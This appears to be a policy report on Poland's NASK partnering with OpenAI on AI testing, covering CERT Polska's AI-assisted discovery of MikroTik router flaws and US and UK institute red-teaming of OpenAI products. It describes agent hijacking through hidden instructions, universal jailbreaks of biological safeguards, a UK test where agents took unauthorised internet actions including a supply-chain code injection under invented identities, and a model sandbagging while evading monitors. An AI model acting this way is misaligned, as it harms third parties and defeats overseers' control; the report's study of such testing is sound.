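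NASK can also look for failures that depend on a cue, as Dubiński did, but OpenAI would have to provide more than a free account. For example, it could describe the kinds of bad examples it had found in its training data so that NASK could design tests around them. The filter that uses internal signals would require even more trust.

Among the agreement's three tasks, the centre has the strongest record on safeguards and the weakest on evaluating more capable AI systems. It appears to have published no pre-release test of a frontier model. The OpenAI models in its papers were already on sale, and OpenAI has since replaced them with much stronger ones. Its published safety work deals mainly with what models write, whereas the greatest concern about frontier models is increasingly what they do as agents. The centre has not published a study of uplift, the extra help a model gives people with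 something dangerous.

Testing a model before release also differs from writing papers because a developer may give testers only a few weeks and change the model during that time, while a research team can spend a year on an experiment. A set of Polish tests on one unreleased model would be a sensible first project, since it would use what NASK already does well and show whether the centre can work that quickly.

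## How CERT Polska used OpenAI models to find router flaws

NASK's practical experience with OpenAI's technology comes mostly from CERT Polska. In September 2026 the team published six flaws in MikroTik's router software, after a CERT Polska researcher used two OpenAI models to help search it. Seven weeks later, PurePC's *NASK będzie testować bezpieczeństwo modeli OpenAI* (2026) presented the October agreement as the next stage of the same cooperation, although the two have less in common than that suggests. Still, the router research is well documented and shows how a Polish public body works with a frontier model in practice.

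### Access to GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 2 July 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *USA otworzyły Polsce dostęp do potężnej technologii AI. Tylko nieliczni ją mają* (2026) first reported that NASK had received GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for finding and analysing software flaws. A few days earlier, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that attackers would use advanced AI for mass attacks within months.

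Spider's Web's *Polska dostała specjalną AI. Użyje ją, by nas chronić* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not sell this model to everyone because the ability that helps a defender find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. A public chatbot can't distinguish between the two, so it often refuses both. Under trusted access, OpenAI instead requires selected organisations to show that they work on systems they are authorised to test and that their purpose is defence. They then get a model that will trace possible attacks, take malicious programs apart and check whether a patch fixes a flaw.

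The arrangement replaces refusals, which apply to anyone who asks, with vetting. Vetting prevents misuse only as long as the approved organisation controls its own accounts and staff. That risk is reasonable with a national response team, which already handles secrets of this kind, but it explains why OpenAI keeps the list of recipients short.

NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, told Rzeczpospolita that technology companies prefer to share new tools with partners who are trustworthy and skilled enough to use them fully. NASK was using the model to scan its own products and the systems that Polish public offices and companies rely on, and planned to use it on malicious software and in digital forensics. Marcin Dudek, who heads CERT Polska, thought the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. Finding flaws used to take rare knowledge and a lot of time, but models can now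 work through large amounts of code quickly, and defenders have more known flaws than they can fix.

Sources use three names for this access. Daybreak is OpenAI's whole cyber defence programme. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber as the part of Daybreak that supplies governments, and Rzeczpospolita uses the two names in the same way. CERT Polska credits GTAC, which it spells out as "Government and Trust Agency Collaboration". The abbreviation could also stand for "Government Trusted Access for Cyber", which is much closer to OpenAI's usual wording. The names very probably refer to one arrangement, the government branch of Trusted Access for Cyber.

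Polish outlets also disagreed about how early Poland got the model. CentrumXP reported that Poland was the third country in Europe to get it, while Interia Biznes' *Polska z dostępem do OpenAI* described it as the third in the world. OpenAI set up partnerships with Poland and seven other countries within about a month but did not give individual dates, so the order is uncertain. Poland could plausibly be third in Europe if France and Germany came first and one leaves out Britain, which has its own partnership with OpenAI. The claim that Poland was third in the world is much harder to believe, and probably began as a shortened version of the European claim.

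### Automated fuzzing before the OpenAI model

CERT Polska was already using language models to look for flaws. Its *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (May 2026) described fuzzlab, a research project that automates fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program random or deliberately malformed data until something breaks. A crash often points to a memory-handling mistake that an attacker may be able to exploit.

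Fuzzing itself needs little human effort, but preparing for it takes hours. Someone has to read the documentation and write a small test program that calls the software correctly. After a crash, someone has to work out whether the cause is a new flaw, one already found, or a mistake in the test program.

In fuzzlab, a language model does much of this within a fixed procedure. First, statistical models rank functions by how likely each is to contain a flaw. They use several dozen signals, such as how a function handles memory and how often programmers have recently changed it. The language model writes test programs for the riskiest functions and corrects them if they fail to run. The fuzzer then works in cycles, normally ten, and gives more computing time to the test programs that keep reaching new parts of the code. After a crash, the language model judges whether the bug is real. It also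 monitors the whole process for problems, such as a sudden drop in how much code the tests reach.

Ordinary code controls when to call the language model and when to stop. CERT Polska describes the model as a "specialized operator" and says its narrow limits make it reliable. By May, the project had nearly 3,000 test programs and about 35 million test files. Its first campaigns found real flaws in ModSecurity, which filters traffic to web servers, and in Oracle VirtualBox, which runs one computer inside another. CERT Polska still called the project a proof of concept.

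Fuzzing is best at finding flaws that make a program crash, but a router that lets a stranger in without a password keeps running normally. Several of the MikroTik flaws caused no crash, so CERT Polska needed a method that compares what the router does with what it should do.

### The RouterOS laboratory

MikroTik is a Latvian manufacturer whose routers run an operating system called RouterOS. A router connects a private network to the internet, so whoever controls it can watch or redirect much of the traffic. CERT Polska named the models it had used, GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6-sol, in its 5 September advisory, *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited*. It credits the researcher Sławomir Rozbicki with finding the flaws.

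Before the search began, the team built an isolated laboratory, documented the system's architecture and wrote rules for running tests safely. *ИИ разобрал патч MikroTik за час и нашёл полный вход без пароля* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the laboratory had 40 virtual routers, 39 saved states to which the researchers could return them, and 24 releases of RouterOS. A virtual router runs the real operating system on an ordinary computer, so an agent can break and restore it repeatedly. An agent that looks for ways into routers should also have no connection to other people's routers. OpenAI's own test agents had shown that summer what can happen when a controlled environment is not fully isolated.

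The agent created and restored the machines, and downloaded and compared releases. It read the public standards for internet protocols, analysed the compiled program with the tools that human specialists use, and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. People chose which parts of RouterOS to examine and supervised the work.

Keeping so many old releases helps to establish who is at risk. CERT Polska (2026) traces one of the six flaws back only to version 7.20, another to 7.9 and three to 6.0. Testing only the latest release would show that a flaw exists but not that many older routers share it.

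### Testing a protocol out of order

CERT Polska's team modelled protocols as state machines and checked what happened when a stage was missing, repeated or out of order, a method it said "proved particularly effective".

A state machine is a list of the situations, or states, a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A cash machine, for example, waits for a card, then a PIN, then an amount, and only then pays out. While it is waiting for a PIN, only a correct PIN should move it to the next state. A tester tries the wrong events on purpose, such as entering an amount before the PIN, inserting the same card twice or cancelling halfway through. If the machine pays out before anyone has entered a PIN, it has a serious flaw, even though each of its parts may work correctly.

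Logging in to a router follows a similar sequence, with more stages and more kinds of message. With 10 kinds of message, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five messages, and the programmers probably considered only a few of them. A human tester will try the dozen that look most suspicious, but an agent can try far more and use the public standard to work out what the right response would have been at each point.

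Two of the six flaws fit this pattern exactly. In each, a part of RouterOS let a connection reach a stage meant only for logged-in users. Antipov writes that one of these systematic checks led the team to half of the combination attackers were using to take over routers.

### Checks by people

Before accepting a flaw that an agent reported, the researchers reproduced it on a real RouterOS system and then again on a machine in a clean state, in case an earlier experiment had left the router in an unusual condition. They also ran negative controls, which are tests that should fail if the explanation is right. For example, if an agent's script for entering a router without permission also gets into a router that lacks the supposed flaw, the agent has probably used a valid key left in the laboratory. Finally, the researchers assessed how much damage each flaw could do.

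CERT Polska said the models "significantly accelerated" the analysis and the search through hypotheses, but stressed that the result did not come from a single prompt. People still did the most laborious work: preparing useful background on RouterOS, designing a safe laboratory and its tools, choosing where to look, verifying results, rejecting false conclusions and documenting the real effect of each flaw.

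This account comes from CERT Polska itself, and its specialists have some reason to emphasise what specialists contribute. They also had a reason to overpraise a tool that few others can get, but they mostly did not. The advisory gives no figure for how much the models sped up the work.

The dates give a rough idea of how quickly the work went. *SSH Pre-Authentication Rekey State Bypass in MikroTik RouterOS* (2026), the CVE Program's entry for one flaw in the public catalogue that numbers known software flaws, records that CERT Polska reserved the flaw's number on 29 July, less than four weeks after the news of its access. Organisations can reserve numbers in advance, and Rozbicki may have started before July with other tools. Even so, this was quick work on a system that attackers have examined for years.

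### The six flaws

The table describes the flaws by type. Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to a machine remotely. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is critical. In its advisory, CERT Polska gave scores only for the three flaws it considered most important.

| Number | Part of RouterOS | Type of flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67276 | SSH login | Incomplete check of a user's key | 9.2 |
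| CVE-2026-86060 | SSH login | Unsafe handling of usernames | 9.2 |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Bandwidth test | Missing login check | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-67279 | SSH server | Stages accepted in the wrong order | none given |
| CVE-2026-67278 | Certificates and SSH client | Faulty check of digital signatures | none given |
| CVE-2026-67281 | Web interface | Use of memory before it is set | none given |

Two of these flaws together gave an attacker full control of a router without a password or key if the router accepted SSH connections from the internet. CERT Polska named the combination MikroTrick.

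### From the first attacks to the technical analysis

The earliest known attacks took place on 2 September. On 3 September MikroTik released patches for four versions of RouterOS and called the update important, but held back the details to give administrators time to install it. For the first time, the company also sent a warning to the phones of people who used its app.

CERT Polska had reported its findings to MikroTik privately and planned to publish them together with the patches, but MikroTik released the patches sooner than CERT Polska expected. *MikroTrick* (2026), CERT Polska's technical analysis of 22 September, describes how the team then compared the new software with the old to see whether MikroTik had fixed the reported flaws, and noticed an unrelated change. Meanwhile, users were posting logs from their routers online. Some showed a failed login, after which a new administrator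 account appeared in the same session.

CERT Polska compared the patch with the logs and worked out the flaw behind both within an hour. It gave the flaw the number CVE-2026-86060 and sent MikroTik the details with a working demonstration. On 5 September it published all six flaws.

Accounts that credit AI with discovering six unknown flaws are slightly wrong, because attackers were already using one of them, CVE-2026-86060, and MikroTik had already patched it. The update checked for a trace that the attackers left, so MikroTik must have known something about the attacks. CERT Polska reconstructed this flaw independently, which was useful to administrators, but it had reported only the other five in advance. The title of Antipov's article translates as "AI took apart a MikroTik patch in an hour and found a full login without a password". The agents probably helped, since comparing versions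 was one of their regular tasks, but CERT Polska gives equal weight in its analysis to the logs that users had posted.

CVE-2026-67279 is better evidence for the method. It was the other of the two flaws combined in MikroTrick, and CERT Polska reserved its CVE number five weeks before the earliest known attack. The Polish researchers apparently found it independently of the attackers, and perhaps before them. If every router had received a fix for it in August, the combination would not have worked.

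That supports Dudek's point about repairs. The models shortened the search, but MikroTik still had to write the fixes, test them on several versions and persuade owners to install them. Its first fix for CVE-2026-67278 was incomplete, and MikroTik repaired the flaw again in later releases after a report from Robert Żegleń.

The hour that CERT Polska needed is also worrying, because anyone can download a patch and compare it with the previous version. Attackers used to need some days to understand a fix that a vendor released without an explanation. If a good team with AI agents now needs an hour, a criminal group with similar tools may not need much longer, and withholding the explanation mostly keeps administrators from understanding the flaw. CERT Polska gave a similar reason for publishing early, saying that others had begun to reconstruct the flaws from the patches. It left out the code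 and details that would have made attacks easier to automate.

### Which two flaws made up MikroTrick

The advisory of 5 September did not identify the two flaws that were combined. It described three of the six, and two of those concerned SSH logins and had the same very high score. Reporters inferred that these were the two. Security Affairs' *Your MikroTik Router May Already Be Compromised*, for example, named CVE-2026-67276 and CVE-2026-86060.

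The technical analysis of 22 September instead names CVE-2026-67279 and CVE-2026-86060. Antipov explains that the difference matters because an attacker must already know a username and part of that user's key to use CVE-2026-67276, while MikroTrick required neither.

The mistake could also have left some routers exposed. According to CERT Polska's catalogue entry, CVE-2026-67276 affects only version 7 of RouterOS, while both halves of MikroTrick also affect version 6. The owner of an older router who trusted the early reports could have concluded that the attack did not affect it. MikroTik's general advice to update was right for both versions, so the mistake did not harm anyone who followed it.

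The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026) records that on 10 September CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2026-86060 and the bandwidth-test flaw to its list of flaws under attack. It added CVE-2026-67279 on 25 September, three days after the Polish analysis. Many organisations use this list to decide what to patch first, and for two weeks it lacked one of the two flaws in the combination. Severity scores would not have helped much either, because they rate each flaw separately. CVE-2026-67279 does not give an intruder administrator's rights on its own and is so dangerous only when combined with a second flaw.

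### How many routers were at risk

The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed devices, counted at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH open to the internet on 5 September. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* quotes the figure with the foundation's caveat, "no vulnerability check". The scan detected whether a device responded but did not check its software, and some of the routers already had the patch.

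The number of routers that attackers took over is unknown. MikroTik said most configurations were not at risk, and ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) notes that the default firewall on home routers blocks such connections from outside. Two days after the Polish advisory, ThaiCERT knew of no confirmed victim count or identified attacker. CERT Polska traced the successful attacks it had seen to a single internet address, which may mean one group was responsible.

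### Testing software with AI and testing AI

CERT Polska used AI to find flaws in ordinary software, so its success is no evidence that the AI Safety Research Center can judge whether a new OpenAI model is safe to release.

Some of the skills carry over to testing AI agents, which also requires an isolated laboratory, a way to return everything to a clean state and controls that expose false results. CERT Polska's researchers have also seen how these models behave over long tasks and which false conclusions they tend to reach, and they could share that knowledge with the centre. It is less clear whether a team that depends on a company's models can assess them impartially.

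NASK could also use the RouterOS laboratory to test AI models. It could give several models the same old releases, without any hints, and count how many of the six known flaws each one finds. If it also gave the task to specialists working without a model, it could estimate uplift, which the September research can't do because it had no such comparison group. The main problem is that CERT Polska has now published the flaws, so newer models may have been trained on them. NASK would do better to use flaws that it has found but not yet disclosed, and to test the models without internet access.

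### Dependence on a foreign supplier

With OpenAI's models, CERT Polska reported several serious flaws in a product used around the world and helped administrators understand an attack while it was happening. But it got its best model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, because an American company offered it and, according to Rzeczpospolita, the White House approved. Not long before, the US government had blocked all foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds, and Poland lost access. The European Commission had asked for access to tools of this class and failed to get it. A change in US policy could end CERT Polska's access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the same way.

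Using a foreign model can also put confidential information at risk. The risk is small with RouterOS, which anyone can download, but NASK also scans systems that Polish public offices use. If GPT-5.5-Cyber runs on OpenAI's servers, as the company's commercial models do, code from those systems and evidence of unrepaired flaws may pass through computers that Poland doesn't control. A contract can limit what OpenAI keeps and who may see it, but Poland would struggle to check whether the company complied.

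Losing access to OpenAI's models would probably slow CERT Polska down without stopping it. The team says the laboratory, the background material and the verification took the most work in the RouterOS project, and all of these stay in Warsaw. CERT Polska also designed Fuzzlab so that researchers can switch language models, in the cloud or on their own machines, without changing the rest of the process. Other public bodies that want to use foreign AI without becoming dependent on it could copy that design.

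Alternatives to restricted models are also becoming easier to find. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, considered it almost certain that competition would soon lead some company to offer such a model to everyone, and wrote that people can get similar results by adapting weaker models. *Wpływ rozwoju modeli AI na dynamikę zagrożeń*, by the security team of Poland's financial regulator (CSIRT KNF), lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as commercially available from 9 July, a week after the news about NASK. One of the two models in the router research came from that generation, although CERT Polska used it through its government access.

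CSIRT KNF also points to the many Chinese models that anyone can download and run locally. No foreign government can switch off a local copy, and users can keep all their data on their own machines. CSIRT KNF also sees a danger in local use, because no provider can monitor or block abuse. CERT Polska might also have to accept a weaker model, and it is hard to say how much that would matter until someone repeats a search like Rozbicki's with a local model.

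A response team that refused OpenAI's model on principle would keep its independence, but the argument for refusing is weaker if attackers will soon have comparable tools anyway. Dudek thought his experts "absolutely" need such models to find flaws before attackers do. The sensible course is to use the access while it lasts and keep a local model ready in the same laboratory, even if it is worse. The experts would be harder to replace than the model. In July, Rzeczpospolita introduced an interview with Nielek by describing the model as a force multiplier that lets the best specialists work much faster and more effectively. There may be fewer such specialists in future if the next generation learns by checking an agent's work and never has to find a flaw alone.

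## What OpenAI's work with the US and UK institutes produced

In the summer of 2025, testers from the US and UK institutes found serious flaws in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI fixed many of them quickly. OpenAI cited the institutes' work as a precedent for its agreement with NASK. But the testers had experience with earlier models and could see parts of OpenAI's systems that customers can't, and neither OpenAI nor NASK has said that NASK will get similar access.

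### The first agreements and the test of o1

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2024 it was testing some of them before release, and in April it agreed with its new American counterpart to test models jointly.

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024, separately with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. It would also suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with the British institute. OpenAI signed voluntarily, but the public knew from the first day that the agreement included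 early access.

The two institutes tested o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December 2024. They published a summary on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the US institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of four challenges. In the UK institute's tests, o1 solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks and the best older model solved 46%. The institutes warned that small differences might be within the margin of error.

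The version of o1 the institutes received also had trouble using software tools, so the testers wrote workarounds. A better version might have scored higher. The UK institute kept its biology results private. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

The o1 test measured what the model could do. In 2025 the institutes began attacking OpenAI's products to find weaknesses the company could fix.

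### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, including sites where that person has logged in. The American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used early access to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the released version.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

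CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which uses instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about 50% of the time. If an attacker could make three independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. According to OpenAI's post, people at CAISI first believed the flaws were harmless, then changed their minds. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* relies on that post but attributes the early belief to OpenAI's engineers, which, if true, would make the case for outside testers even stronger.

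OpenAI didn't specify what it changed. Removing any necessary part of a combined attack stops it, so OpenAI could have fixed the two conventional flaws and left the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions unchanged. A year later, OpenAI was still working to prevent hijacking. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that defences against hidden instructions in outside material succeed 99.79% of the time in OpenAI's automated tests, up from 96.23%. About one such attack in 500 still works in those tests, and an agent that reads thousands of web pages may encounter many attempts.

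### Safeguards against biological misuse

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, testers at the British institute tried to get past the safeguards that keep people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, methods that work for many harmful requests. These are more dangerous than a trick that works once, because after one person discovers them, others can reuse them without much skill.

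OpenAI gave the testers several kinds of access that an ordinary customer doesn't have:

| Access | Use in testing |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Finding flaws before the public depends on the safeguard |
| Models with some refusals removed | Separating the model's behaviour from the effect of its filters |
| OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse | Checking whether the safeguards enforce the rules |
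| Written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Seeing why a monitor missed a harmful request |
| Selected protections and account bans switched off | Testing one part at a time without losing the account |

CyberScoop also lists training data among the things that OpenAI and Anthropic shared with governments. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention any.

The testers attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings.

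The British institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI wrote that some led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and some led it to retrain its classifiers, the small models that sort harmful content from harmless. One group of flaws had let harmful material pass in or out without the moderation system checking it. OpenAI didn't say whether it had fixed all the flaws.

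OpenAI reported that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Banning attackers before they finish is a realistic standard for a safeguard, since no filter stops everything, but it depends on OpenAI noticing when a banned person returns with a new account.

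The improvement in the safeguards is hard to measure without attack success rates for both May and August. The UK institute's contribution to it is also hard to judge, because OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

### Why these tests were useful

Deep access mattered most in the biological work, because it let the British testers see which layer of protection had failed and tell OpenAI what to fix. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these failures would have been much harder to find without that access. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the public was.

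In the American case, skill seems to have mattered more. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving it unfiltered models or internal documents. The team succeeded because it included specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. Either group alone might have stopped at two flaws that looked harmless or at a hijacking attack that OpenAI's other protections would have contained.

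This is the most encouraging part of the precedent for NASK. NASK could form a team of a few people from CERT Polska and a few of its own AI researchers. The team could start with an agent that OpenAI already sells, which would require little special access, but it would still need OpenAI's permission for the riskier attacks.

Matching the British team would take longer. According to its *Fourth progress report*, the UK AI Security Institute had a technical team of more than 30 researchers in May 2024, a year before the biological tests began. The Americans could also call on specialists from other agencies. The National Security Agency's helped with the cyber tests of o1, and the National Institutes of Health's helped with biology. The two institutes are also supposed to exchange staff under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain.

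OpenAI's engineers were also available to fix the agent's flaws within a day and to meet the UK institute every week, so the work relied heavily on OpenAI's staff time. NASK should ask for a named contact and a deadline for replies, which would be easier for OpenAI to provide than access to an unfiltered model.

The repeated rounds of testing were also important because a fix can fail or create a new weakness. A team that tests only once, before a release, reports the problems it finds and has to trust that the fixes work. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value" than single tests.

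### How the American institute became CAISSI

The American body has had three names in a little over two years. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the complaint given as the reason, that "censorship and regulations" had long been used under the guise of national security. The UK had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that February.

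The change at the American institute was partly political, but the testing continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The work on ChatGPT Agent a month later supports that view.

The latest name came from a broader executive order, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies now have to write "super intelligence" or "SI". "It's not artificial, it's super," Trump explained in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, saw the label as part of an effort to change how people talk about an unpopular technology.

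The order is almost certainly the reason for the centre's new name, though NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* doesn't explain or date the change. It probably took place between 29 September and 23 October, when OpenAI used the new name in its announcement about NASK, with "standards" and "innovation" swapped. The name has no technical meaning. The centre still tests the same kinds of models, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

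The centre's tasks have also changed little since 2025. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last task could become awkward for NASK. It may want to learn from the Americans, but it belongs to an EU member state, and the EU has legal powers to test models.

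### Changes in access in 2026

The centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* confirms that OpenAI's was one of them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said in May 2026 that developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

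A month later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the order does not compel developers to share information about their models, so they can decline.

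Thirty days is enough to measure what a model can do. But at the pace of the 2025 biological tests, it would allow only about four weekly meetings, whereas the UK institute and OpenAI worked together for about three months. A tester with only a month would have to leave many fixes unchecked or keep testing after the release.

### A British test that went wrong

In July 2026 the British institute learned how risky deep access can be while testing seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated computer networks. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and connected the agents to the internet to see what a capable attacker could do.

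The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* states that an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions the institute counted, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project using invented identities. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

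GPT-5.6 Sol caused the other two, both in a single run. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model had registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the set-up didn't work. One of Sol's 35 runs went wrong, compared with nine of Mythos 5's 43. But Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, so the runs weren't fully independent and the figures are a weak basis for comparing the two models.

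The institute accepted part of the blame. It had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could do with the internet. Some task descriptions were also wrong, so an agent could conclude that the task was impossible within the rules. The institute also had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the tests began, the UK AI Security Institute had publicly reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

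Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI learned of it on 3 August. The company then promised to review how it handles outside tests, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers should report incidents.

NASK will probably have to meet stricter conditions as a result. It could point to the isolated laboratory that CERT Polska built for the router research, but it would have to show that the same precautions work when the agent itself is being tested. The UK institute plans to monitor agents during tests and to justify internet access each time, and NASK could reasonably adopt both rules from the start.

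### Published findings on newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the model's safety report, called a system card, the company said Astra was better aligned than Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

On 28 September the British institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will build into their own systems.

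Both results can be true because everyday coding gives an agent little reason to attack anyone. A model could behave better on average and still behave worse in the rare situations where an attack would help it finish a task, and a developer that relies on the average would miss this. The finding would have been more useful before the release, but it is a good argument for outside testers, who can choose a question that the developer didn't ask or emphasise.

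Future testers may also learn less from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can control this reasoning better than Sol can and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. An institute with full access to the reasoning would still need other ways to check whether a low score was deliberate.

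The American centre has published much less about OpenAI's recent models. The named models in NIST's list of assessments for 2026 are Chinese, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The centre has probably tested OpenAI's models too, since it has an agreement with the company and has done more than 40 evaluations, but the public can't learn from unpublished results. In December 2024, the results of the American tests of o1 were public two weeks after the model's release.

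### The objection that OpenAI controls the testing and the story

Critics of these arrangements can point out that the success rate of the 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent, the repair within a day and the British view of the improved safeguards all come from OpenAI's post. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had deep access, but refers readers to the companies for the details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also refers readers to the companies.

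Both institutes endorsed the post, so it is unlikely to contain serious factual errors. The bigger worry is that OpenAI could choose which flaws to describe, and a company would rather describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it left open for months.

Governments also want other things from OpenAI. In July 2025, while the biological tests were under way, Britain and OpenAI signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. Most of it concerns the use of AI in public services and investment in infrastructure. It mentions a possible expansion of the work with the British institute, but is "voluntary, not legally binding". Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that governments that depend on OpenAI's tools may be more likely to favour it in their policies. They may also be reluctant to publish results that embarrass the company.

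The UK government and its AI Security Institute have replied to parts of this criticism. The institute says the companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended working directly with developers as a way to find and fix flaws before many people use a system. The institute also says developers continue to cooperate because its evaluations are rigorous. NIST likewise presents its agreements as a way to bring about voluntary improvements.

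Narayan's argument is convincing as far as repairs go. OpenAI would hardly have given weekly meetings and special versions of its safeguards to a tester it was on bad terms with. But the public can't judge from good cooperation how well a particular product did. The British trends report covers two years of tests, but techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the results are aggregated, even though the level of protection varies substantially between developers. A school or hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which developers did badly.

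The institute's conduct in 2026 is a better answer than any of these statements. It published an unfavourable finding about OpenAI's newest model less than a month after release, and it disclosed its own failed test in detail. Evidently a body without legal powers can criticise a company it depends on for access. But the British institute tests many developers' models and is well enough regarded that ignoring it would hurt OpenAI. NASK has neither advantage yet, so it has a greater need for a written right to publish.

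## OpenAI's agreements with South Korea and Japan

Japan's AI safety institute signed a loosely worded agreement with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, and South Korea's signed one on 16 June, both before NASK did. These agreements are closer to the Polish one than to the American one of 2024, because they are mainly about exchanging knowledge of how to test AI, and the parties announced nothing about early access to models.

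### Japan's memorandum of May 2026

The Japan AI Safety Institute announced its agreement with OpenAI in *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) ("We have signed a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI of the US"), which gives the date, the parties and a short summary. The document is called a "Memorandum of Cooperation on Cooperation". Its purpose is to "explore opportunities for cooperation on AI safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models.

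The two sides agreed to exchange views on safety in particular industries, share what they know about testing methods, and continue a dialogue on safety and cybersecurity. They also agreed to discuss what kind of test could work in many countries.

The attention to industries is useful because a general benchmark may not cover what a particular industry needs to know. A hospital needs to know how often a chatbot invents a dose, and a bank needs to know whether someone can talk the chatbot into revealing a customer's account details. The Japanese institute could collect such questions from companies, and OpenAI could explain which of them its own tests already cover.

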